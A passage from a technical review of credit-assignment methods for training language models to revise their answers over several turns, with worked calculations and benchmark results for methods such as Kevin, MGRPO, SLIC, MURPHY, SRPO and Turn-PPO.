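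They began with two simple rules. Giving each turn only its own score failed to reward a poor early kernel that led to a fast one. Giving every turn the best score in the exchange ignored what each turn had contributed. They then tried two forms of discounted return for turn t:

sum: Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

max: Rₜ = the largest of rₜ, γ rₜ₊₁, γ² rₜ₊₂, …

They tested both with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8. The example below applies the sum with γ = 0.4 to the four maths rollouts and normalises the results within each turn.

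| Rollout | First attempt's return | First attempt's advantage | Revision's advantage | Advantage under a shared final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, then right) | 0.4 | −0.56 | +1 | +1 |
| B (right, then right) | 1.4 | +1.30 | +1 | +1 |
| C (wrong, then wrong) | 0 | −1.30 | −1 | −1 |
| D (right, then wrong) | 1.0 | +0.56 | −1 | −1 |

The revisions get the same advantages as before, but the first attempts in A and D now have advantages of the opposite sign. Training now discourages A's wrong first attempt, though less than C's, because A's led to a repair. It now encourages D's right first attempt, though less than B's.

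This change depends on scoring the first attempt, because the discount matters here only in relation to that attempt's own reward. If only the last attempt earned a reward, the first attempts' returns would be 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0. Normalising them within the turn would give +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any discount above zero, the same as sharing the reward.

Failing the first attempt on purpose doesn't raise the expected return under the sum either. A right first attempt gives an expected return 1 + γ(p − q) higher than a wrong one, where p and q are again the chances of a right revision after a right and a wrong attempt. The difference is positive for any γ below 1.

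The max rule gives the first attempts returns of 0.4, 1, 0 and 1. B and D get the same return, so a correct first attempt isn't penalized when the revision makes the answer wrong.

The rules differ more for kernels. Suppose the first kernel fails and the next three are correct, with speedups of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2.

| Turn | Own score | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Max, γ = 0.4 | Max, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
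| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.11 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.48 | 2.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.70 | 2.30 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Under max with γ = 0.4, a correct kernel's return exceeds its own score only if the next kernel scores more than 2.5 times as much, so the rule is close to giving each turn its own score. Under the sum with γ = 0.8, the failed first kernel has a higher return than the fast last one.

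That matters because Kevin compares all the turns written for a task in one group, rather than normalising within each turn. In the final run, each group had 64 turns, from 16 exchanges of four turns. An early turn has more later scores to add up, so its return tends to be higher simply because it is early. If every kernel in a four-turn exchange had the same score, the first turn's return would be 1.6 times the last turn's with γ = 0.4 and almost three times with γ = 0.8. An offset that depends only on the turn's position roughly cancels over many samples, but it adds noise, and the larger discount factor adds more.

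Baronio and colleagues found that the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, while max with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. They used the sum with γ = 0.4 for the final model and tested it on 100 new tasks, with 16 exchanges of eight turns each.

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Mean speedup of the best kernel | Tasks with a kernel at least 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
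| Before training | 56% | 0.53 | 10% |
| Single-turn GRPO | 82% | 0.85 | 16% |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10 | 20% |

Training on several turns made the kernels faster on average but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. The share of tasks with a kernel faster than the reference was also the same, 43%, so Kevin's higher mean comes from larger speedups on some tasks. These figures count the best kernel from any turn in each exchange, so they don't show whether the last revision was the best. The table also doesn't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of training on revisions.

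### Revisions with unequal starting points

Revisions that follow different first attempts can differ in difficulty. In one, the model may only have to leave a correct answer alone, while in another it has to find a mistake it has just failed to notice. The average score of all revisions isn't a fair baseline for either.

These errors cancel on average but add noise, as with the shared reward. At Gemini 1.5 Flash's success rates before training, the average squared weight on a revision is 0.24 when the baseline is the group average and 0.15 when it is the correct expectation for each kind of attempt.

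The problem is worse when the model has nearly stopped correcting itself. Suppose that in eight exchanges four right answers stay right, one wrong answer gets repaired and three stay wrong. Five of the eight final answers are right, so GRPO gives the repair an advantage of +0.77, the same as each of the four answers that stayed right. Suppose instead that the model revises a single wrong attempt eight times and succeeds once. The success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If it revises a right attempt eight times and always keeps the answer, all eight revisions get zero. Comparing revisions of the same attempt gives a rare repair a much larger advantage and stops rewarding the model for the luck of starting from a right answer.

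MT-GRPO doesn't solve this for the last turn. It samples no alternatives there, and it computes the outcome advantage by comparing final answers that follow different earlier turns.

Fair groups can also leave GRPO with no difference in reward to learn from. If each of the eight revisions of a wrong attempt has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail in about 43% of groups. The true share would probably be higher, since some mistakes are much harder to repair than others.

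### Several revisions of the same attempt

*Multi-Layer GRPO* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of group for maths. The method, MGRPO, first applies ordinary GRPO to a set of first attempts. It then adds a short prompt, such as a suggestion to double-check, samples several revisions of each attempt and runs GRPO again on the revisions. It discards a group if the first attempt and all its revisions are wrong.

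A first attempt's advantage doesn't depend on any revision's score, so the two layers affect each other only because they update the same weights. The paper nevertheless describes the second layer as an implicit reward for the first.

The results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The middle column shows what happened when the model revised its answers after training on first attempts only.

| Test | First attempt | Revised, before training on revisions | Revised, after training on revisions |
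|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80.9% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| GSM8K | 83.4% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| Minerva Math | 35.1% | 36.1% | 39.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.9% | 45.5% | 50.4% |

Training on revisions added between 2.2 and 4.9 points. On MATH, this training changed the revised answer from wrong to right on 3.0% of problems and from right to wrong on only 0.1%.

The larger gain on MATH, 6.6 points, is surprising because it came before the model had trained on revisions. When Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini on single attempts, revising still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. Ding and colleagues score the middle column by an unusual rule that gives half credit in some cases, so it may not be comparable with the others. The first-attempt figures match those of ordinary GRPO on all four tests, so they probably come from the model before its second layer of training. The reinforcement learning baselines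 write only one answer. Because none of them trains on revisions with a shared reward or a mixed group, the experiment can't show that grouping by first attempt caused the improvement.

Tang and colleagues train MM-ReCoder, their model for reproducing charts, with a version that needs fewer outputs. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes one program for a chart and then eight revisions of it. GRPO compares the eight revisions and updates only the revision turn. This takes nine outputs per chart, whereas MGRPO with eight attempts and eight revisions of each would take 72. But a single first attempt has nothing to be compared with, so this stage can't reward it directly. The second stage therefore samples eight complete exchanges and gives both turns of each exchange the same advantage, which means that revisions are again compared even though they start from different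 first attempts.

After supervised training on 160,000 pairs of charts and programs, more than 80% of the model's second turns repeated the first. Tang and colleagues therefore trained it on 7,000 examples in which the revision had clearly improved the chart before starting reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the current model writes each first attempt, so its mistakes become harder to improve on as training continues. First attempts also got better during the stage that updated only revisions, as they did in the DeepMind experiment.

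They report that the two stages together worked better than other strategies they tried. The finished model scored 86.5% on the rule-based measure of ChartMimic, a chart benchmark, 9.1 points higher than an earlier model trained on the same charts. That difference reflects everything in their training, including the reward and the extra examples, so we can infer little from it about the effect of the grouping.

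### First attempts and refinements in one group

Critique-GRPO deliberately puts first attempts and revisions in the same group. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, 2026) developed it for problems where every sampled answer is wrong, so the model learns nothing from GRPO. The model reads a critique of each failed answer and writes a refinement. The method adds a few refinements to the group, choosing correct ones first, and subtracts the whole group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

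Suppose eight first attempts fail and one correct refinement is added to the group. The average reward is 1/9, so the refinement gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failed attempt gets −0.11. This comparison is unfair because the model had a critique when it wrote the refinement but not when it wrote the first attempts. If the critique had made success certain, the refinement's fair advantage would be zero.

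But the method doesn't train the model to write that refinement in response to a critique. The loss uses the refinement's probability given only the question, as though it were a first attempt. This treats all nine outputs as answers to the same question, so a common baseline makes sense. The mismatch is now in the sampling, because the model had seen more than the question when it wrote the refinement. The loss also gives more weight to tokens to which the model currently assigns low probability. If no refinement is correct, training adds failed ones at random, but every reward in the group is then zero, so the model learns nothing from it. If some are correct, training chooses those first, so the update resembles imitation of successful answers more than an ordinary policy gradient.

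How often this helps depends on the critique. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four tries on 29% of its training questions. It solved 7% of those questions when told that its answer was wrong, and no more when also given the correct final answer. It solved 55% when given step-by-step critiques from another model.

On Qwen3-8B, Critique-GRPO raised average first-attempt accuracy over eight tests by about 4.5 points compared with GRPO. With critiques written by the model itself, it gained 16.7 points on AIME 2024, or five of the 30 problems. These results are evidence that revisions can supply useful training examples, but the model answered only once in these tests, so they don't show whether it got better at revising.

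### Turn-level and trajectory-level credit on the same task

*SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these choices on analogue circuit design. A small language model changes the sizes of components, a simulator reports how the circuit performs, and the model tries again for up to eight turns. At each turn during training, their method samples several candidate edits from the same history, compares them and updates the model on all of them. It then picks one candidate and continues from there. Reward from later turns doesn't pass back to earlier ones, and the computation grows linearly with the number of turns.

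An early experiment with Qwen2.5-7B had three targets per circuit and included trajectory-level GRPO, which gives every turn the same advantage based on the final result. The table shows how often a design met all three targets within eight turns.

| Training | Circuit types seen in training | New circuit types |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47.6% | 33.9% |
| Trajectory-level GRPO | 48.6% | 55.4% |
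| SLIC, continuing from a random candidate | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| SLIC, continuing from the best candidate | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| SLIC, favouring better candidates | 64.6% | 66.1% |

The turn-level versions beat the trajectory-level version by about 15 points or more on familiar circuit types. On the new types, of which there were only three, they ranged from 2.8 points behind to 10.7 ahead. The trajectory-level version also learned only from the final result, while SLIC used a score for every turn, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the amount of feedback from the effect of how training assigns it. When the researchers moved to four targets and a newer 4-billion-parameter model, trajectory-level training on the final reward became unstable, and they report no score for it.

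In that harder setting, they compared SLIC with MT-GRPO instead. Their version of MT-GRPO branches three ways at each of the first three turns and passes advantages from later turns back without a discount. It evaluates 66 candidates per task, about as many as SLIC's 64.

| Training | Circuit types seen in training | New circuit types |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn GRPO | 61.6% | 47.6% |
| MT-GRPO, four turns | 81.2% | 58.3% |
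| SLIC, random candidate, eight turns | 87.1% | 70.6% |
| SLIC, random candidate, four turns | 89.5% | 69.3% |
| SLIC, best candidate, eight turns | 66.5% | 43.9% |

Xu and colleagues attribute SLIC's lead over MT-GRPO partly to credit assignment. One edit changes several components at once, and adding later advantages mixes its effect with the effects of later edits. The shorter exchanges don't explain the difference, since SLIC did about as well when trained with four turns as with eight.

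Another difference that might explain SLIC's lead over MT-GRPO is how the two methods treat invalid edits, which produce no usable measurement. The MT-GRPO version gives these a reward of −0.1 and normalises them together with the valid ones. Suppose three valid designs score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and a fourth edit is invalid. The valid designs get advantages of +0.45, +0.58 and +0.70, so training barely distinguishes the best of them from the worst. SLIC normalises valid designs separately, which gives −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and computes a separate advantage for validity. In a separate test, this change alone raised SLIC's success by 6.2 points on familiar circuit types and 4.9 on new ones. SLIC led MT-GRPO by 5.9 and 12.3 points, so the normalisation could account for all of the lead on familiar types and a good part of it on new ones. SLIC also compared eight candidates at a time instead of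 three, which could account for some of the lead too.

Always continuing from the best candidate lowered performance by about 20 points on familiar types and by more on new ones. Training this way includes fewer histories in which the last edit made things worse, so the model gets less practice at recovering. The same could happen in answer revision if training always passed on the best first attempt, since the model would then have few mistakes to correct.

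SLIC did well without passing any reward back, whereas in Kevin, scoring each turn alone wasn't enough. The difference is probably due to how the scores treat partial progress. In Kevin, a kernel one syntax error away from working scores zero, so its value appears only in a later turn. In SLIC, a circuit that misses one target still gets credit for meeting the others, so its score already reflects much of its progress. A maths checker treats near misses as harshly as Kevin's does, but it provides no test log or error message, so a wrong solution gives the next turn less to work with.

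## Branching from an attempt to measure what it was worth

An attempt that scores zero can still lead to a good revision. A single revision gives little evidence of how likely that is, because it either works or doesn't. Branching gathers more evidence by having the model write several independent revisions from the end of the same attempt. The fraction that succeed is an estimate of the attempt's value, which is the chance that a revision of it will be right. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate because it averages random samples.

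Branching estimates the value of an attempt without the second network that PPO uses as its value model. The estimate is right on average for the current model, while a value model can make the same error every time. Branching requires generating several extra outputs for each attempt.

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced VinePPO, which applied this estimate to training language models on reasoning problems. As *ATPO* describes it, VinePPO samples extra "vine" rollouts to get more accurate values than PPO's value network provides. VinePPO branches inside a single solution. *ATPO* argues that the units such methods use, tokens or short segments, don't carry over naturally to dialogue, where each decision is a whole turn. *ATPO* therefore branches between turns, and uses the variance of the estimated values to decide where to expand the tree. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement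 Learning* (2025) also branches only at whole agent steps. It compares outcomes both within a tree and between trees, and reports better results than independent rollouts while using a smaller sampling budget.

Subtracting the average value of all attempts at the same problem from each attempt's value gives that attempt's advantage. As the number of revisions grows, this advantage approaches what a perfect value model would give.

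### How many revisions to sample

When the total number of outputs is fixed, sampling more revisions per attempt means sampling fewer attempts. Suppose an attempt and a revision take the same amount of compute, and we can generate 72 outputs for one problem. We could sample 36 attempts with one revision each, or 8 attempts with eight revisions each. At Gemini 1.5 Flash's success rates before training, using eight revisions instead of one reduces the average squared weight on a first attempt from 0.24 to 0.11. But the update then averages over 8 attempts instead of 36, so its variance is about twice as large. For training first attempts on this problem, one revision each is best, and two are almost as good.

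Several revisions per attempt work better than one when attempts differ little in value and luck accounts for most of the difference in outcomes. If half of the failed attempts have a 5% chance of repair and half have a 15% chance, the best number of revisions is about six, and the variance is a third lower than with one. So branching is most useful for telling failed attempts apart. It also makes the comparison between revisions fair, because they all start from the same text, but this calculation doesn't count that benefit.

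Branching takes less computation when the shared part of the exchange is long. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common layout in which the model first writes M complete exchanges and then N extra continuations from points inside each one. A continuation that starts partway through takes about half as much computation as a full exchange on average, so the total is equivalent to M(1 + N/2) full exchanges. With M = 4 and N = 2, the model produces 12 endings with the computation of eight full exchanges, but those endings come from only four independent openings.

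### MURPHY's tree of failed programs

*MURPHY* (2025) applies branching to code repair. For each problem, the model writes eight programs, and the checker scores each one by the share of unit tests it passes. If a program fails any test, the model sees the problem, the program and the test feedback, and writes eight revisions. A branch ends when its program passes every test. With two turns, the tree contains eight first attempts and up to 64 revisions.

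Once the tree is complete, rewards travel back from the revisions to the programs they came from. The paper compares two rules for this:

MARS: credit = the larger of the program's own score and the highest credit among its revisions

MERS: credit = (own score + γ · average credit of its revisions) / Z

Here γ is a turn-level discount, and Z keeps credits comparable between programs. In two-turn training, Z is 2 for a first program that fails and 1 for a program with no revisions. GRPO then compares credits within each set of siblings, so it compares first attempts with each other and each revision only with other revisions of the same program.

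A small tree shows how the rules differ. Programs X and Y fail every test and get four revisions each, while Z passes on the first attempt. One of X's revisions works and none of Y's do. The table uses γ = 1.

| First attempt | Own score | Scores of its revisions | MARS credit | MERS credit | Advantage, own score only | Advantage, MARS | Advantage, MERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −0.56 |
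| Y | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 | −0.84 |
| Z | 1 | none | 1 | 1 | +1.41 | +0.71 | +1.40 |

Under either rule, the successful revision of X gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Y's revisions all failed, so each gets an advantage of zero.

With γ = 1, MERS is the average score over two attempts, if a program solved on the first attempt also counts as solved on the second. X therefore gets the average of 0 and 0.25. A program that passes no tests can never get more than 0.5, even if every revision works. Training still pushes X's probability down, but less strongly than Y's.

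### What MARS's optimism costs

MARS gives X the same score as Z, although three of X's four revisions failed and Z needed no revision. Neither rule rewards failure more than success, so MARS doesn't create SCoRe's potential incentive to fail first, though it can remove the incentive to get the first attempt right.

Suppose the model solves a problem on half of its first attempts, and each revision of a failed program has a 40% chance of working. With eight revisions, at least one works 98% of the time. Nearly every first attempt gets a credit of 1, and in about 93% of groups all eight first attempts do. First attempts in those groups receive no update from the reward, although half of them are wrong. If training used only the first attempts' own scores, all eight scores would be the same in fewer than 1% of groups.

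The maximum also ranks failed programs less reliably than the average does. Suppose each revision has a 10% chance of repairing one program and a 30% chance of repairing another. With eight revisions of each, the average ranks the better program first 76% of the time. The maximum, which MARS uses, does so only 41% of the time, because more than half of the comparisons end in a tie. The maximum also gives a program more expected credit when it is revised more times. For the program with a 10% chance of repair, expected credit rises from 0.34 with four revisions to 0.57 with eight.

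*MURPHY* defends the maximum by arguing that a failed program is useful if its feedback makes at least one repair possible. This matches a pass@k target, which counts a problem as solved if any of k samples solves it. The maximum suits a system that can write many revisions and keep one that passes the tests better than it suits a system that writes a single revision, for which the average matters. *MURPHY* also doesn't claim that MERS gives an unbiased estimate, since its normalisation depends on how the sampled tree turned out.

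Both rules benefit from tests that determine when revision stops. The model never revises a program that has passed, so the tree contains no rollouts in which a revision makes a correct answer wrong. Intrinsic self-correction has no tests to prevent such revisions, so a tree for that setting would also have to branch from correct attempts.

### Results after three attempts

The paper used MARS to train three models on 1,000 coding problems, with two turns per exchange. At test time the models could make up to three attempts, with feedback from visible tests, and the last program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. One baseline, µCode, trains a separate verifier to score programs. The other, GRPO-MT, samples 72 first attempts, adds one revision to each that fails, and gives every turn of an exchange the final score.

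| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO-MT | µCode | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 46.0% | 41.9% | 41.5% | 52.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 29.6% | 33.6% | 31.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 80.1% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 53.9% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 93.5% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 70.9% | 71.4% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

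*MURPHY* scores highest in every row. Its largest lead is 6.2 points, for OLMo on HumanEval. That lead is over the untrained model, because both baselines made OLMo worse. On Qwen3-4B, it leads by about 1.5 points, or two to three problems on HumanEval.

Harder problems left more room for improvement. On the medium problems of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition tasks, Qwen3-4B trained with the paper's method solved 66.2% after three attempts, compared with 59.5% for GRPO-MT and 61.2% for µCode. On the hard problems it solved 21.3%, compared with 18.3% for GRPO-MT and 18.1% for µCode. After five attempts, more than it made in training, it solved 24.3% of the hard problems, compared with 19.1% for GRPO-MT and 20.1% for µCode. The paper says the advantage compounds over successive corrections, but on the hard problems the lead over the untrained model was 3.6 points after one attempt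 and 5.1 points after both three and five.

MURPHY also outperformed GRPO-MT with other test procedures and more training data. On HumanEval, Qwen3-1.7B trained with MURPHY scored 2.7 to 5.6 points higher than when trained with GRPO-MT, across three different schemes for revising programs. With training sets of 1,000 to 4,000 problems, the average lead was 3.9 points on HumanEval and 5.1 on MBPP.

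These comparisons don't show how much of MURPHY's lead comes from sending rewards back to earlier attempts. MURPHY also compares revisions of the same program with each other, which GRPO-MT doesn't do, and it spends most of its samples on revisions. The sampling budgets differ too, but they favour GRPO-MT, which can generate 144 programs per problem, while MURPHY generates at most 72. Isolating the effect of sending rewards back would require an experiment that keeps MURPHY's tree and sibling groups but gives each first attempt only its own score.

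### MARS against MERS

We learn more about credit assignment by comparing the two backup rules, because in two-turn training they differ only in the credit they give to failed first attempts.

| Model and test | MARS | MERS, γ = 1 | MERS, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 86.6% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 62.0% | 60.9% | 60.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 52.2% | 41.9% | – |
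| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 39.7% | 34.4% | – |

MARS leads by about a point on Qwen, which is no more than the variation between runs, and by 10.4 and 5.3 points on OLMo. OLMo did no better on HumanEval with MERS than with GRPO-MT, and did worse than before training, so the method's success on OLMo depends on the choice of rule.

*MURPHY* attributes this to averaging, which dilutes rare successes. Dilution alone can't be the reason, because GRPO rescales the credits. If all eight first attempts pass no tests and only one has a successful revision, that attempt gets +2.65 and the others −0.38 under both rules. Partial scores make the difference. Suppose program P passes 60% of the tests, one of its eight revisions passes all of them, and the other seven pass half. Program Q passes 70%, and so do all its revisions. MARS gives P a credit of 1 and Q 0.7. MERS gives P about 0.58 and Q 0.7, so it ranks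 Q higher even though only P has a revision that passes every test.

That may well happen often with a weak model. But most of OLMo's advantage on HumanEval was present before any revision, and better credit for useful failures does not easily explain that. It would be wise to repeat the experiment on other weak models before relying on MARS.

### The cost of the tree

With eight samples at each branching point, a third turn could add as many as 512 programs per problem, bringing the total to 584. Training with the third turn brought no clear benefit. After three-turn training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 83.9% on HumanEval and 62.2% on MBPP with three attempts, compared with 86.6% and 62.0% after two-turn training.

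*MURPHY* reduces computation by discarding part of the tree before the update. Its better method, InterP, keeps only the groups of revisions whose scores vary most. This left 40 of the 72 programs and lowered accuracy after three attempts by only 0.4 points on HumanEval and 0.8 on MBPP. Pruning individual programs within each group instead lowered accuracy by more than two points on both tests.

| Time per training step | Full tree | With InterP |
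|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 30.5 s | 30.5 s |
| Running tests | 4.9 s | 4.5 s |
| Other rollout work | 19.9 s | 17.8 s |
| Updating the model | 17.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Total | 72.7 s | 57.2 s |

The update became 74% faster, but the whole step became only 21% faster, because InterP can drop parts of the tree only after the model has written and tested all of it.

This kind of pruning can deny credit to the programs that are easiest to repair. It happens before rewards propagate back, and a group in which every revision passes has no variation. If InterP drops that group, the program it came from gets only its own low score, whereas a program with a mixture of good and bad revisions keeps its credit. The small loss in accuracy suggests that groups in which every revision passed were rare or that dropping them mattered little.

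### Restarting inside an attempt

Branching can also start in the middle of an attempt, before the mistake. To measure how much the starting point matters, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026, *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*) took failed solutions to problems from the AIME 2026 maths competition, cut each at ten equally spaced points, and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the examples they show, the success rate was high at early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low. This gives a fairly good estimate of where a solution goes wrong, but it takes 160 continuations per solution.

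Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, choose the starting point with much less computation. Their method, SRPO (Self-Reset Policy Optimization), tells the model that its answer was wrong, shows it the solution as numbered steps, and asks for the first faulty one. On coding problems, 98% of the replies were about nine tokens long. Training then restarts just before that step. RRPO (Random-Reset Policy Optimization) restarts at a random step, which provides a baseline for measuring the value of choosing the step.

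With eight rollouts per problem, the model in both methods writes four solutions from scratch and four continuations from the restart point. GRPO compares each set of four separately. For the continuations, the update covers only the new text, so the steps before the restart get no credit or blame. Both methods use branching to evaluate ways of continuing from a given point, while MURPHY uses it to evaluate the attempt itself. The model also continues without the discarded mistake in its context, so the training teaches it to avoid the error, not to revise a finished answer.

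The theoretical argument for choosing the restart point comes from an older algorithm, conservative policy iteration. A state is improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least τ, and p is the share of visited states that are improvable. If nothing can be gained elsewhere, random restarts give an average gain of only about pτ. Detecting a signal that is p times as large takes 1/p² times as many samples. Samanta and colleagues prove that an oracle that recognises improvable states removes this 1/p² factor and raises the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor proportional to 1/p. If one state in ten is improvable, the sample requirement falls by a factor of 100 and, with the theorem's constants included, the guaranteed improvement rises fivefold.

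The theorem covers a single update with a perfect oracle. It leaves out the search for improvable states, which takes about 1/p queries per state, though each query takes little compute. SRPO replaces the oracle with the model's own guess and uses GRPO instead of the theorem's algorithm, so the theorem explains why a good choice should help but doesn't predict the size of the gain.

### What the restarts achieved

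Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of maths, science and reasoning questions. SRPO gave the best result on seven sets with Qwen and six with OLMo, while RRPO was comparable to ordinary GRPO. So branching didn't help much by itself, and the improvement came from choosing where to branch. On new olympiad problems, which most resemble the training data, Qwen scored 25.5% after training with SRPO, compared with 26.0% before. The improvements elsewhere may therefore come more from general habits of reasoning than from better maths.

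On coding problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO achieved a higher pass rate than GRPO and reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast. Training and evaluation used the same problems with different unit tests, so the results measure how fast the model learned those problems. Each SRPO run took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO run. If the reported speed-up counts training steps, it shrinks to between 1.3 and 2 times in hours of training. SRPO used only 8% more tokens, and the extra time came largely from waiting for a failed solution before choosing a restart point.

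Judged against Claude Opus 4.5, about half of the model's guessed restart points came before the first real error, and the other half kept the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the retained steps were sound and in 16.3% when they weren't, so better guesses would probably help.

Restarting from failures also produces many groups with no signal, because all four continuations have the same result. This happened in 87.5% of groups at the start of training, when only 3.9% of continuations passed, and in 65.6% by the end, when 12.5% passed. That is one reason to keep writing some solutions from scratch. When Samanta and colleagues used all eight rollouts for restarts, results were worse on most of the tests.

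Jeon and colleagues tried adding words such as "wait", or an instruction to try another way, to the end of the retained text, but the model's success rate hardly changed. The same instruction raised it substantially when it came as a new message from the user. The value of a partial solution therefore also depends on how the exchange continues, so a Monte Carlo estimate is accurate for revision only if the branches use the prompt that the model will see when it revises.

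The paper's own method, UPTURN, trains a network with 130,000 parameters to choose where to cut a failed solution, and leaves the language model unchanged. It rewards each cut with the average success of the continuations from it. GRPO compares several cuts in the same failed solution, so an easy problem doesn't make every cut look good. Average accuracy over four models and six maths tests rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. Some of the gain may come from solutions that had previously run out of space, because the model was told after the cut to resolve the problem concisely, and the total length stayed within the original limit.

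### What branching needs

The first requirement is a state that training can restore. This is easy for a maths solution or a self-contained program, because the transcript is the whole state and the model can read it again. An agent that has edited files or placed an order needs a copy of its environment from before each branch. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes. A box pushed against a wall can be stuck for good, and trying another move then means going back to an earlier position.

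The checks also have to be quick, because a tree requires many of them. Unit tests took less than 7% of each training step in *MURPHY*. A human judgement or a slow simulation would be much harder to repeat 72 times for every problem.

An attempt needs more sampled revisions when success is rare, because otherwise all of them often fail and its estimated value is zero. To make better use of samples, *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses an adaptive tree, in which a scorer gives promising partial exchanges more branches and stops weak ones early. It reports improvements of up to 5.0 points on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software. But if the scorer determines which branches continue, their average success no longer estimates how often the model would normally succeed from that point.

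Djuhera and colleagues accept this and use the tree only to find better training examples. Their method tries several moves at each turn, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and trains on the surviving exchanges with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or GRPO. With beam search, which follows two partial exchanges at a time, generating rollouts takes about twice as much computation as usual. Success rates rose by up to 15 percentage points on two puzzles and a shopping task, and the model needs no search after training. For learning to revise, this kind of selection gives the model too little practice at repairing bad attempts, a drawback that SLIC's results suggested.

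## Value models at token level and at turn level

PPO does not need to branch, or sample several revisions of every attempt, because it uses a value model's predictions instead. Those predictions can be wrong, and how much harm the errors do depends partly on whether the model makes a prediction at every token or once per turn.

### Credit for a wrong first attempt

In the earlier GAE example, the predictions were 0.5 for the problem and 0.3 after the wrong first attempt. With turns as steps, the surprises are −0.2 for the attempt and +0.7 for the successful revision. A token-level value model with perfect predictions places the same surprises at single tokens. In the remainder problem, −0.2 falls at the false claim that 192 leaves remainder 1, and +0.7 falls at the correction, perhaps 500 tokens later.

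GAE multiplies a later TD error by λ for each step in between. If λ = 0.95 and each token is a step, the TD error at the correction counts toward the advantage of the false claim, 500 tokens earlier, with a weight of 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion. If each turn is a step, the weight is 0.95. The table gives the first attempt's advantages, computed without a discount.

| Value model | λ | 50 tokens before the false claim | The false claim | Rest of the first attempt |
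|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token level | 0.95 | −0.02 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Token level | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.70 |
| Turn level | 0.95 | +0.47 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| Turn level | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The first row looks best, but it works only if the value model detects the mistake. It then penalises the false claim, leaves the rest of the attempt almost alone, and ignores whether this particular revision happened to succeed. Suppose the network still predicts 0.5 after the false claim, when the true chance is 0.3. The error then shows up only in the revision, where the surprises average −0.2. At turn level, −0.19 of this reaches the first attempt, but at token level practically none does. More rollouts won't help unless the prediction improves, which requires the network to detect an arithmetic mistake that the language model has just made.

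Setting λ to 1 removes the decay, because each token's advantage becomes the return minus the prediction at that token, but it also brings back the variance. With a 0.3 chance of success, the revision's result has a standard deviation of 0.46. This noise enters the advantage of every token in the first attempt, and it is more than twice the magnitude of the −0.2 that training has to detect.

A turn-level λ of 0.95 doesn't avoid this, since it lets through 95% of the same noise, but a turn-level λ is easier to tune than a token-level one. A value of 0.5 halves the weight of the revision's surprise, however long the turns are. At token level, a weight of 0.95 over 500 tokens requires a λ of about 0.9999, and the same λ gives a weight of only 0.36 over 10,000 tokens.

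Turn-PPO (Li et al.) concludes that token-level PPO needs both λ and the discount γ at 1, because even a small reduction in either leaves early tokens with almost no credit over thousands of steps. This is right for γ, because a lower γ shrinks the reward. A lower λ leaves the reward intact but makes the credit given to early tokens depend on the value model's accuracy.

### Turn-PPO on shopping and box-pushing

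Turn-PPO uses the value model's prediction at the last token of each query or tool output to compute one advantage for the response that follows, and it clips that response as a unit. It takes no more computation than token-level PPO because the policy and value networks still process the same text.

Li and colleagues tested it on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on WebShop, where the model searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. The table gives average rewards.

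| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
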